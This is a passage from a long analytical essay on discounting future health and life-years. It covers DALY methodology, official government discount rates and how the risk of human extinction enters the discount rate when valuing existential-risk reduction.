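Greaves argues that the condition fails in a well-run health system. A richer society will pay more for each year of life, so it will already be funding any treatment that is good value today, and the invested money will go to treatments that cost more per life-year. If the cost per life-year of the last treatment worth funding rises from $1,000 to $2,653 over the 20 years, the fund saves 1,000 life-years at either date. This argument assumes that future governments set their health budgets sensibly. A donor who expects malaria treatment to remain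 underfunded for decades may still have a reason to wait.

Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that costs and benefits must be in the same unit before comparing dates. If money is discounted at 3% a year and life-years at 1%, the money value of a life-year rises by about 2% a year. The net benefit of a postponed programme therefore grows in the long run at about 2% a year but is discounted at 3%, so endless delay cannot be the best choice.

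A long delay can still be best, however. Take a programme that costs $100 million whenever it runs and saves lives that people today value at $110 million. Running it now gives a net benefit of $10 million. In 50 years the lives will be worth $299 million, and the net benefit of $199 million has a present value of $44 million. This is about the best date, and after 200 years the present value is down to $15 million. Starting at once is best only if the benefits are at least three times the costs, three being the ratio of the two discount rates. The reply rules out waiting for ever but still implies that a marginal programme should be left to the next generation.

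With a discount rate of zero on life-years, the present value rises the longer the programme is delayed. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept this and call it a serious drawback of a fixed zero rate. They answer that if a society kept postponing healthcare, its present members would be worse off than later ones. The present members' claim to help would then grow until the discount rate on health was high enough to end the delay.

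The argument from postponement is weaker against spending to prevent extinction, because nobody can reduce this year's risk next year. Investing the money could pay for lower risk later, but only if humanity survives until then.

### How the Global Burden of Disease study changed its method

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the original DALY with a 3% discount rate and weights that depended on age. In the revised version of 1996, a year lived at age *x* had the weight

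0.1658 *x* e^(−0.04*x*)

The age weight is zero at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25 and falls below 1 after about age 54. Murray gave the middle years more weight because children and old people depend on adults of those ages. Fox-Rushby (2002) describes a second justification, from economics, which values people by their productivity, as one might value machines. Critics answered that every year of life has equal value. Murray and his colleague Arnab Acharya replied that the weights were fair because everyone can expect to pass through every age.

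The 3% rate was a compromise. Murray thought it was about the lowest rate that economists who reason from investment returns would accept, and the highest that public health practitioners would. He and Acharya called the exact number "entirely arbitrary". From 1996 the study also published results without discounting.

Murray and his colleagues dropped both the discount rate and the age weights in the 2010 edition of the study. Fleurbaey and Zuber quote their view that a year of healthy life is equally important "regardless of the year in which it is lived". *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* gives the more practical reason that the change made DALYs easier to calculate and interpret.

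The formulas show what this did to the value of preventing a death.

| Age at death | Years left | 3%, age weights | 3%, equal weights | No discounting, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 82.5 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 82.5 |
| 25 | 58 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 58 |
| 80 | 10 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10 |

*DALYs for one death. The years left are illustrative, except for the newborn, where 82.5 is the study's original standard for girls.*

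Discounting alone gives more relative weight to deaths among the old, because more of a child's lost years lie far ahead. Without discounting, a newborn's death counts about eight times as much as an 80-year-old's, but at a 3% discount rate it counts only three and a half times as much. Age weights raise the ratio back to eight. Dropping both discounting and age weights therefore left this ratio much as it was, and mainly reduced the relative weight of deaths among young adults. A death at 25 used to count about as much as a death at birth and now counts 30% less than one.

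The world total went up because removing the 3% discount rate makes a newborn's death count 2.7 times as much and an 80-year-old's 16% more. Murray had chosen the constant in the age weights so that they would not change the total. Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues (2006), in *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors*, tested these choices on data for 2001. Illness and disability made up 36% of the burden with a 3% discount rate, but just over a quarter without discounting, because the burden from early death increased more. Malaria and measles rose in importance while heart disease and stroke fell, but the order of the major causes changed little.

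The discount rate matters much less for ranking diseases than for measuring the burden of extinction. Current DALY figures for diseases are undiscounted, so they are not in the same unit as an extinction burden discounted at 3% a year.

### The disease eradication and research paradox

Murray and Acharya thought that there was only one strong argument for discounting health, which they called the disease eradication and research paradox:

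1. A disease will destroy a certain number of healthy years every year for ever.
2. A programme of research or eradication has some chance of ending the disease, perhaps after a long delay.
3. Without discounting, the expected benefit of the programme is infinite, however small the chance and however long the delay.
4. Treating today's patients has only a finite benefit, so the whole health budget should go to research and eradication.
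5. That would demand an excessive sacrifice from people alive now, so we should discount future health.

Giving What We Can illustrates the third step with an HIV vaccine, which would prevent infections indefinitely. Lopez and colleagues point out that the argument uses discounting as a tool to protect the present generation and does not claim that later health matters less. GiveWell was not convinced, and noted that the argument simply assumes the result is obviously wrong.

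Suppose the disease destroys 1 million healthy years a year and research has a 10% chance of ending it in 20 years' time. The same money could instead save 5 million healthy years through treatment.

| Discount rate | Period counted | Expected benefit of research |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | no limit | 1.8 million DALYs |
| 0.1% | no limit | 98 million |
| 0% | 1,000 years | 98 million |
| 0% | no limit | infinite |

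Treatment is better at 3% and research is better in every other row. The infinite benefit disappears with either a tiny discount rate or a finite period, so the paradox does not support 3% in particular. Infinite totals also cause problems when the present generation's interests are not at stake. A research project with a 20% chance of success has the same infinite expected benefit as one with a 10% chance, although it is clearly better. The problem comes from adding up benefits over unlimited time, which people who value all years equally have as much reason to avoid as anyone else.

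Fleurbaey and Zuber add that real budget choices are rarely all-or-nothing. If we move some of the money from research to treatment, we probably delay the end of the disease without preventing it. In the example, ending it a month earlier saves about 83,000 healthy years. Even without discounting, that benefit is finite, so we can compare it with what the same money would do for patients today.

Only the worry about sacrifice remains of the paradox. In the example, research at a low discount rate is worth about twenty times as much as treatment, and someone may still feel that today's patients have a special claim. Murray seems to have decided that the discount rate should not be used to account for such a claim. He and his colleagues later wrote that we should not escape the paradox by "the artifact of discounting future health" but should recognise that fairness also influences social choices.

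Delaying research that would end a disease prolongs the disease by some years before the benefits arrive, but delaying research that would prevent a permanent loss, such as extinction, risks the loss happening first. Fleurbaey and Zuber's point about delay therefore does not reduce the stakes of preventing extinction to a month or a year of ordinary harm, and only the discount rate or a time horizon keeps the loss finite.

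When the stakes are finite, however, a government need not spend its whole budget on reducing extinction risk. In the standard case, research that lowered this year's chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 800 million expected DALYs at a discount rate of 0.1%, and about 27 million at 3%. But the tenth such reduction might cost far more than the first. A government should move money to treatment once another dollar would save more healthy years there than in research, which can happen at either rate. A low discount rate is a strong reason to spend more on preventing permanent losses, but the right amount also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

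### Official rates

Agencies that decide which treatments to fund have kept discounting health. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) discounted health at 1.5% until 2004, when it raised the rate to 3.5%. Its 2022 manual kept 3.5% as the standard rate for both costs and health but allows 1.5% for some treatments that restore very ill people to lasting good health. The World Health Organization's 2003 guidance on cost-effectiveness recommends discounting both at 3% and also testing the results with a 0% rate for health.

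In the United States, Circular A-4 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) governs the analysis of federal regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should show results at 3% and at 7%. They may also try lower rates for effects on later generations, though Viscusi objects that the circular leaves these rates open-ended. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB proposed a default rate of 1.7% in April 2023 and settled on 2.0% that November.

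In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 circular and reinstated the 2003 one. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency also removed a link to the 2% guidance when it changed the discount rate for one of its tools. OMB does not appear to have replaced the 2003 circular since then. A federal programme of disaster-prevention grants has also returned to a 7% rate, according to a webinar by the consultancy Michael Baker International (2026). The rates that OMB (2026) published in March apply to leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness analyses, not to regulation.

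None of these rates was designed for valuing extinction risk, but we can see how each would affect the standard case if it stayed constant forever.

| Official rate | Money value of a life-year stays fixed | Money value rises by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (US, 2023 circular) | 400 million | no limit |
| 3% (US, lower rate; WHO) | 267 million | 800 million |
| 3.5% (NICE) | 229 million | 533 million |
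| 7% (US, higher rate) | 114 million | 160 million |

*Expected burden for all future people, in DALYs a year, with no separate allowance for extinction.*

A rising value of life increases the burden by 40% at a 7% discount rate and triples it at 3%. At 2%, the rise cancels the discount rate completely, so the total is finite only if the evaluator sets a horizon or allows for the chance that humanity will not survive.

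## The chance of extinction as a reason to discount

An evaluator who rejects pure time preference counts every generation equally. If the growth term also cancels, the evaluator still has one reason to discount later years, which is that humanity may be extinct by then.

### From survival odds to a discount rate

Let *T* be the unknown date at which humanity ends, and *w*(*t*) the wellbeing of everyone alive at time *t*. Someone who counts all years equally values a future that ends at *T* by adding up *w*(*t*) until that date. Since nobody knows *T*, the evaluator has to average this sum over all the possible end dates. Time *t* contributes only in futures where humanity lasts beyond it, and with a constant hazard *h* the probability of that is e^(−*ht*). The average is therefore

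E[∫₀ᵀ *w*(*t*) d*t*] = ∫₀^∞ *w*(*t*) Pr(*T* > *t*) d*t* = ∫₀^∞ *w*(*t*) e^(−*ht*) d*t*

The last expression is the formula for discounting at the rate *h*, even though the evaluator never treated later years as less important. In the standard case, a rate of 0.1% gives an average survival time of 1,000 years, and multiplying this by 8 billion people gives the total of 8 trillion life-years. The 37% of futures that last longer than this average account for 74% of the expected life-years.

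An evaluator who discounts only for extinction would count a year of life in 2126 in full if we knew that humanity would still exist then. The size of *h*, unlike that of ρ, is a question of fact, so evidence can change our estimate of it.

The derivation takes *h* as given, so it needs modifying for spending that lowers *h* itself.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern formally defend this approach in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting* (2020). Stern also led the Stern Review, so the defence is not independent. The paper starts from a proposal by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi to judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being each person in it. With *N* people, that chance is 1/*N*, so our expected wellbeing is the average over everyone. When the number of people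 is fixed, the best society is therefore the one with the highest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally.

This breaks down if the number of possible people is infinite. An equal chance above zero for each would add up to more than 1, and a chance of zero for each would add up to nothing. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern instead make the chances equal on the condition that a person's generation comes to exist. If *S*(*t*) is the probability that humanity survives to generation *t*, and *N*(*t*) is the number of people in it, the chance of being a particular member of that generation is

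*S*(*t*) / Σ *N*(*s*)*S*(*s*)

The sum in the denominator, over all generations *s*, is the expected number of people who will ever live. If the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year, someone who would live 693 years from now has half the weight of someone alive today, because humanity has a 50% chance of lasting that long. If that future person exists, we are as likely to be that person as anyone else.

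The method works only if the expected number of people is finite, as it is in the standard case. The expected number would be infinite if the population grew by 0.2% a year for ever and the annual chance of extinction was 0.1%. It would also be infinite if there were any chance, however small, that a population of constant size would never die out. Wellbeing per person must also be limited, since ever-better lives could make expected total wellbeing infinite even if the expected number of people is finite.

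When these conditions hold, the resulting plan is consistent over time. Once humanity has survived a century, the survival probabilities for years 200 and 300 rise by the same factor, so the relative weight of the two years does not change and nobody has reason to abandon the original plan. Greaves's doughnut eater, by contrast, could come to regret an earlier choice. Broome's worry about the past does not arise either, because people who died two hundred years ago certainly existed, so there is no survival probability to apply to them.

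This argument will not persuade someone who believes that the living have special duties to their own children, because it assumes an equal chance of being anyone, which rules out such duties. It also does not provide a value for *h*.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

Stern and his team rejected pure time preference. They used their 0.1% a year only to account for the chance that an event unrelated to climate policy, such as a meteorite or a nuclear war, would prevent a later generation from existing. They also set out what this rate and three higher ones would imply if each were the annual risk of extinction.

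| Yearly rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1.5% | 86.1% | 22.3% | 1 in 3.3 million |

*The Review covers 10 and 100 years; the last column applies the same formula.*

Stern's team used the implied odds of extinction to argue against economists who wanted a higher rate. A rate of 1.5% would mean a 78% chance of extinction within a century, which the team thought implausible. They considered even the 9.5% chance implied by their own rate high, noting that humanity would be unlikely to have survived this long if it had always faced such a risk.

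For discounting money they added the growth term. With consumption per person growing at about 1.3% a year and an η of 1, the total rate is

0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

At this rate, a dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about 25 cents today. Growth alone would reduce it to 27 cents, so the hazard takes off less than three cents, and halving the hazard to 0.05% would raise the dollar's present value by only 5%. Stern's team therefore had little need to get the hazard exactly right. But the standard case has no growth term, which makes the hazard the most important number in the calculation. Halving it in the discount rate doubles the burden from 8 billion to 16 billion DALYs a year.

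Nordhaus and other economists mostly attacked the ethics of the low rate, but some critics have attacked the hazard. Stern's team assumed the annual 0.1% and did not calculate it from the frequency of meteorites, wars or epidemics, so the 9.5% risk per century is also an assumption and should not be cited as a forecast. A constant 0.1% also gives humanity less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. Anyone who uses it is therefore almost certain that the danger will never pass for good, which is hard to justify.

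Both criticisms seem right. They show that Stern's team gave little evidence for the 0.1% figure, and that holding it constant for thousands of years is a much stronger claim than using it for one hundred. Neither shows that the figure is too high for the present century.

### Catastrophe in the British Green Book

Stern's team also acknowledged that a single project is more likely to fail than humanity is to die out, and that a higher rate may suit ordinary public spending. The British government has long used one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury last updated in October 2026, is its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects. Until 2003 the rate reflected what the money could have earned in the private sector, according to HM Treasury. The government then switched to a version of the Ramsey rule, which Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives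 as

*r* = δ + *L* + μ*g*

Here δ is pure time preference (ρ in the standard case), μ is the same as η, and *L* is an allowance for catastrophe. HM Treasury's supplement *Discounting* (February 2026) put δ at 0.5%, *L* at 1%, μ at 1 and growth at 2%, for a total discount rate of 3.5%.

If the 1% value of *L* were the yearly chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last another 100 years on average and would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Extinction would be as likely as not before a child born today turned 70. The Treasury plainly does not believe this. The supplement does say the 1% is for "the probability of catastrophic risk", but its examples are much milder, such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. *L* also includes a small premium because most projects bring larger benefits when incomes are high, which is when people need them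 least.

What *L* includes has never been clear. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) discusses *L* under the heading "Changing life chances", which suggests that *L* covers individuals' risk of death. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom found that *L* combines existential risk, mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities".

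Most of these have no place in a discount rate for future life-years. Obsolescence matters for a railway that nobody may want to use in fifty years, but a year of life does not become obsolete. Individual mortality, which Quiggin put at about 1% a year, is close to the whole of *L*, but it should be left out because others remain to enjoy a project's benefits when one member of a society dies, and the 45 years of remaining life in the standard case already allow for ordinary deaths. The premium for income risk concerns the value of money. That leaves only existential risk, and the Treasury has never said how much of the 1% it accounts for.

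This matters most for the separate rate that the February supplement set for effects on health and life. The Treasury left out the growth term, for the same reason as Greaves, which gave δ + *L* = 1.5%. This was less than half the 3.5% that NICE uses for medical treatments, and it has the same structure as the life-year discount rate of ρ + *h*. But *L* made up two thirds of the 1.5%, so replacing *L* with Stern's 0.1% would lower the rate to 0.6% and raise the burden in the standard case from 533 million to 1.3 billion DALYs a year.

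### Rates that fall with time

The Treasury lowered these rates for more distant years because the future values of δ, *L*, μ and *g* are uncertain. It followed a schedule that Oxera traces to its own 2002 report.

| Years ahead | Standard rate | Health rate | Standard rate without δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% | 2.57% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% | 2.14% |

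*Rates in the February 2026 supplement.*

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. An ordinary benefit a century ahead is therefore discounted at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, 3% for the next forty-five and 2.5% for the last twenty-five, so a dollar of it counts for about 5 cents today. A year of life at that date is discounted at lower rates and counts for 0.28 of a year.

The last column is for a test that the Treasury required for projects with effects lasting more than 50 years. Citing the Stern Review, the Treasury accepted that pure time preference is not defensible where a decision imposes large and irreversible losses on later generations. Officials therefore had to recalculate the result without δ and explain the difference. Extinction is clearly an irreversible loss, but removing δ still leaves the unexplained 1% for *L*.

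Since 2018 the Treasury has also limited calculations of net present value to 125 years. With that limit and the falling health rate, the whole future of humanity is worth about 60 years of life for the present population. Extinction in the standard case then has an expected burden of about 480 million DALYs a year. Dropping the limit and continuing the last health rate forever would raise that burden to about 640 million.

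The rates without δ continued to fall after 125 years and reached 0.86% after year 300. Although this rate included growth, it was lower than the 1% for *L* alone. If the hazard of extinction were a constant 1%, the rate could be this low only if people were also getting poorer, because people must exist to receive a benefit. The schedule makes sense only if *L* declines or most of it is unrelated to extinction.

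### Disasters that people survive

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping *L* at 1% but redefining it as a premium for income risk only. They would leave individual mortality out, account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits, and give disasters a separate term with the opposite sign.

| Component | February 2026 | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
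| Growth term | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment to match other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| *L* | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The small adjustment raises the rate before *L* to 2%, close to the real yield on government bonds and to the answers in Freeman and Groom's survey.

Disasters lower the discount rate because the survivors of a war or a depression are poorer, so an extra dollar does them more good. With an η of 1.25, a dollar is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. A 1% chance that incomes will have halved by some date therefore raises the expected value of a dollar delivered then by 1.4%, whereas a 1% chance of extinction lowers it by 1%. An evaluator who puts both into one term for "catastrophe" is combining a risk that lowers the discount rate with one that raises it.

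Freeman and Groom used the same reasoning to propose a lower rate for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects, *L* would be −0.5% and the rate would start at 1.5%, falling to 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75. Standard projects would start at 3% and fall to 2.5% and then 2.25%. The rates fall because of uncertainty about economic growth, which Freeman and Groom estimated from British data for 1830 to 2025, so the decline gives no information about the odds of survival.

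Freeman and Groom would also abolish the separate health rate. Officials would value health in money, at a value that rises with income by perhaps 2% a year, and discount the result like any other benefit. For ordinary projects this makes little difference in principle, since the rising value cancels the growth term. For social insurance the result is strange, because if the value of health rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1.5% or less, a life-year saved in the future counts for more than one saved today, and after 125 years for more than three times as much. Without a time limit, the total value would be infinite. They avoid the problem in practice by advising against any standard rate beyond 125 years and asking instead for a full analysis of the effects on wellbeing.

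The University of York (2026) reports that the government lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% after the review, so it has accepted at least the main figure. For the standard case, the review's argument matters more than the half-percentage-point change, because an *L* that measures only income risk is no longer even a rough guide to *h*.

### How often would nature end humanity?

Fossils provide a way to check these figures. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how high the yearly risk from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been constant at *h*, the probability of surviving that long would be e^(−200,000*h*). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, that probability is less than one in a million, so a natural risk that high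 is almost impossible. With a risk of 1 in 87,000 it is 10%, so higher risks are unlikely. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, and applying the 10% test to that record lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000.

This evidence could be biased, since nobody could study a record in which humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall modelled this bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their limits. They also found their results consistent with evidence that does not depend on our survival, including the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions.

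At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the probability of humanity surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 10⁸⁷. The rate can therefore be right only if nearly all of the risk is new and comes from human activity.

| Hazard in the discount rate | Chance of extinction in a century | Average survival | Burden in the standard case, DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural limit, genus *Homo*) | 0.01% | 870,000 years | 7 trillion |
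| 1 in 87,000 (natural limit, *Homo sapiens*) | 0.1% | 87,000 years | 700 billion |
| 1 in 14,000 (near-certain natural limit) | 0.7% | 14,000 years | 110 billion |
| 0.1% (Stern Review) | 9.5% | 1,000 years | 8 billion |
| 1% (Green Book's *L*, read as extinction) | 63% | 100 years | 800 million |

*No pure time preference and no time limit. The chance of extinction in the coming year stays at 0.1% throughout.*

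The burden in the first row is almost 9,000 times that in the last, a far wider range than the dispute over pure time preference produced. The three natural limits are upper limits on the hazard, so the burdens beside them are minimum values if only natural risks remain after this year. Few people who worry about extinction expect the other risks to end so soon.

The historical record is too short to help much in estimating human-made risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that long would have been 99% at a hazard of 0.01% a year, 92% at 0.1% and 44% at 1%, so its survival is unsurprising at any of these rates. The 10% test that limits natural risk to 1 in 87,000 a year would rule out only a nuclear hazard above about 2.8%, or 1 in 35, a year.

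## Valuing the reduction of a risk that is part of the discount rate

The extinction hazard *h* can be treated as part of the discount rate only if the project being evaluated does not change it. A bridge that opens in 2060 will save time only if there are still travellers, but building it does not affect whether humanity survives until then. An analyst can therefore take *h* as given and discount the bridge's benefits at ρ + *h*. The same is true of a vaccine against an ordinary disease. A treaty that makes nuclear war less likely is different because its main benefit is a lower *h*.

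### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose that *h* is 1% a year and a policy would eliminate it permanently. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is 37% without the policy and 100% with it. With a population of 8 billion, the policy adds 63% of 8 billion, or about 5.1 billion, expected life-years in the hundredth year. An analyst who then discounts this gain for the 1% hazard multiplies it by 0.37 and gets 1.9 billion. This figure is too low, because the 63% already accounts for survival with and without the policy, and 0.37 is the chance of survival without it.

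The gain over all years, discounted only for pure time preference, is

∫₀^∞ *N*(1 − e^(−*ht*)) e^(−ρ*t*) d*t* = *N*/ρ − *N*/(ρ + *h*)

With ρ at 1%, this is 800 − 400 = 400 billion life-years. Discounting the same gains at ρ + *h* gives 133 billion, a third of the correct value. In general, this mistake divides the value of eliminating the hazard by 1 + 2*h*/ρ. The error is small when pure time preference is much larger than the hazard. For example, the result is only 17% too low when ρ is 1% and *h* is 0.1%, but it is too low by a factor of 21 when ρ is 0.1% and *h* is 1%.

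Leaving *h* out of the rate can also be wrong. A policy that makes only the coming year safer protects a future that still faces all the later risk, so the discount rate has to include that risk. To avoid both mistakes, an analyst can value the future under the hazards people would face with the policy, then subtract its value under the hazards they would face without it.

### Three kinds of reduction

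A one-off reduction lowers the chance of extinction in the coming year by *p* and leaves every later year as dangerous as before. With probability *p* it saves the whole future, which is worth *N*/(ρ + *h*), so its value is

*pN*/(ρ + *h*)

A lasting reduction lowers the hazard of every year by Δ. The future is then worth *N*/(ρ + *h* − Δ), and subtracting its original value gives

*N*Δ / ((ρ + *h*)(ρ + *h* − Δ)) ≈ *N*Δ/(ρ + *h*)²

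The approximation works when Δ is small compared with ρ + *h*. It fails for permanent elimination, where Δ equals *h* and the exact formula becomes

*Nh* / (ρ(ρ + *h*))

| Hazard | One-off cut of 0.1 points | Lasting cut of 0.01 points | Permanent elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 727 million | 6.7 billion | 73 billion |
| 0.5% | 533 million | 3.6 billion | 267 billion |
| 1% | 400 million | 2.0 billion | 400 billion |

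*Value in life-years for 8 billion people, with ρ at 1%. Points are percentage points of risk a year.*

When the hazard rises from 0.1% to 1%, the one-off cut loses 45% of its value and the lasting cut loses 70%, while permanent elimination becomes 5.5 times as valuable. The two cuts lose value because their size is fixed and the future they protect is worth less when the hazard is higher. Elimination always raises the value of the future to 800 billion life-years, so the gain is larger when the initial hazard is higher.

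The one-off formula also gives the expected burden in the standard case, which is the value of removing the whole 0.1% chance of extinction in the coming year. Nobody expects a single policy to do that, so to estimate what a policy achieves, we need to know how many percentage points of risk it removes and for how many years.

### How long a reduction lasts

A lasting reduction is a series of one-off reductions, each of which counts for less than the one before because it is later and because humanity may not survive to benefit from it. If a cut of Δ lasts for *k* years, its value is the value of the permanent cut multiplied by

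1 − e^(−(ρ + *h* − Δ)*k*)

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calls the duration of a reduction in risk its persistence. His examples include a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which the next government might repeal after five years, and a shield in space that protects the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

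| Duration of the cut | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 354 million | 4.0 billion |
| 100 years | 4.4 billion | 77 billion |
| 1,000 years | 6.7 billion | 528 billion |
| For ever | 6.7 billion | 889 billion |

*Value in life-years of cutting a hazard of 0.1% a year by 0.01 points.*

With a ρ of 1%, a century of protection has two thirds of the value of permanent protection, and protection beyond a few centuries adds almost nothing. With no pure time preference, a century provides less than a tenth of the permanent value. Muñoz Morán also finds diminishing returns to persistence, but he warns that the largest values require persistence that may be implausibly long. Few human institutions have lasted a thousand years, so a very large estimate of the value of a law or treaty deserves some suspicion.

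Some well-known estimates assume a lasting reduction in risk, though this is not obvious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He assumed a population of one billion that could last a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that the estimate holds only if the cut applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be no more than about 2 in a million per century. If a policy instead cut only the coming year's risk by one millionth of a percentage point, and the annual risk after that were 0.1%, Bostrom's population would gain 10,000 expected life-years, or 100 lives.

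### No pure time preference

If ρ is zero, the value of a one-off cut is *pN*/*h*. If the cut removes all of the coming year's risk, *p* equals *h* and the value is *N*, or one extra year of life for everyone. The policy removes a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 expected years if the hazard is 0.1% a year, and a 1% chance of losing 100 if the hazard is 1%, so the gain is one expected year in both cases. The 8 billion DALYs in the standard case at a rate of 0.1% are therefore one more expected year of humanity.

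Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed a version of this model that counts in centuries, and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *High risk, low reward*. If each century is worth *v* and the risk per century is *r*, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the future has the expected value of four centuries, and eliminating the risk in this century raises that to five. If the risk is 0.1% per century, eliminating it in this century raises the expected value from 999 centuries to 1,000. In both cases, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, and eliminating the risk for the next ten centuries is worth 10*v*.

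Thorstad uses these results against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else. He finds that the first belief does nothing to support the second, and often undermines it. Taking a fixed number of points off this century's risk is a hundred times more valuable if the risk is 0.2% than if it is 20%. Even a reduction in every future century can have a modest value, given by

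(*f*/(1 − *f*)) × *v*/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by 10% in every century is worth five ninths of a century, and reducing it by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries. Only eliminating the risk permanently has infinite value, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve this.

The model assumes that all centuries are equally good. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, reducing this century's risk by 10% is worth half the value of the present century if that risk is 20%, and 50 times the value of the present century if it is 0.2%. Growth makes every reduction more valuable, but it adds the most value when the risk is low.

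*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, accepts a constant hazard for the sake of argument but questions its size. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's 0.1% a year was too high by a factor of at least ten. At 0.01% a year, a one-off cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth 8 billion life-years instead of 800 million. However, removing a given share of the year's risk is worth the same at either hazard, so a 10% reduction is still worth a tenth of a year.

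One expected year of life for 8 billion people is still a large benefit. The result is mainly a problem for claims that reducing extinction risk is worth millions of times more than any alternative. The result also depends on the hazard staying the same for ever.

### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue more broadly that as the danger of extinction grows, people have less incentive to prevent it.

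In their model, everyone faces the same yearly risk of individual death, *m*, at every age, and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction, *M* (the same quantity as *h*). These risks are the only reasons to discount. A selfish person values next year's consumption only if she is alive to enjoy it, so her discount factor is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), and it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

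If births replace deaths, someone who cares equally about all her descendants can leave individual mortality out of her discount rate, because somebody in the family will consume next year's goods as long as humanity survives. She must still include the risk of extinction, since having more children doesn't protect against it. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene, which loses a whole copy when its carrier dies but gains, on average, only half a copy with each birth. Reproduction therefore offsets mortality only partly, to a degree set by a number α between 0 and 1.

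| Whose future counts | Discount factor | Rate if *M* = 0.1% | Rate if *M* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual's | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| A genetic lineage's | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)^(1 − α) | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| A family's or society's | 1 − *M* | 0.1% | 1.0% |

*Yearly values for a constant population. The rates assume an* m *of 1% and an α of 0.5, chosen for illustration. For society as a whole, the factor applies in the long run.*

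The last row supports leaving individual mortality out of the Green Book's *L*. The table also shows that learning of a higher extinction risk should make people at least as impatient as learning of an equal increase in their own risk of death. Adding 0.9 points to *M* raises every rate in the table by 0.9 points, but adding the same amount to *m* doesn't change a family's rate if births keep up with deaths.

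Growiec and Prettner argue that people who accept that extinction is likely discount the future more, so they value investments with later benefits less, including investments in preventing extinction. Less prevention raises the risk of extinction, which makes people discount the future even more. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on pandemics, climate change and the risks of advanced AI.

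The explanation has a gap, because the discount rate includes only the risk that people believe in. Growiec and Prettner observe that governments behave as if *M* were roughly zero. If so, the risk cannot be making those governments impatient, and the mechanism describes only what might happen if they took it seriously.

Growiec and Prettner also briefly state an exception. People who believe that a policy will lower the risk can approve it and revise their estimate of *M* downward at the same time. But hardly anyone would pay for a policy against extinction without believing that it would lower the risk, so the exception seems to cover nearly every case that matters. The equations do not settle the question, because *M* is fixed in the model and nobody can spend anything to change it.

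### When greater danger weakens the case

The claim holds for reductions of a fixed size, whether one-off or lasting. If a government can cut the coming year's risk by 0.1 percentage points at a given cost, doing so is better value when later years are safe.

Permanent elimination has the opposite pattern as long as ρ is above zero. Many real policies fall in between, because they remove a share of the risk. Inspecting laboratories, for example, might prevent one accident in ten whether accidents are common or rare.

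| Hazard | One-off cut of 10% | Lasting cut of 10% | Elimination after a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73 million | 6.7 billion | 42 billion |
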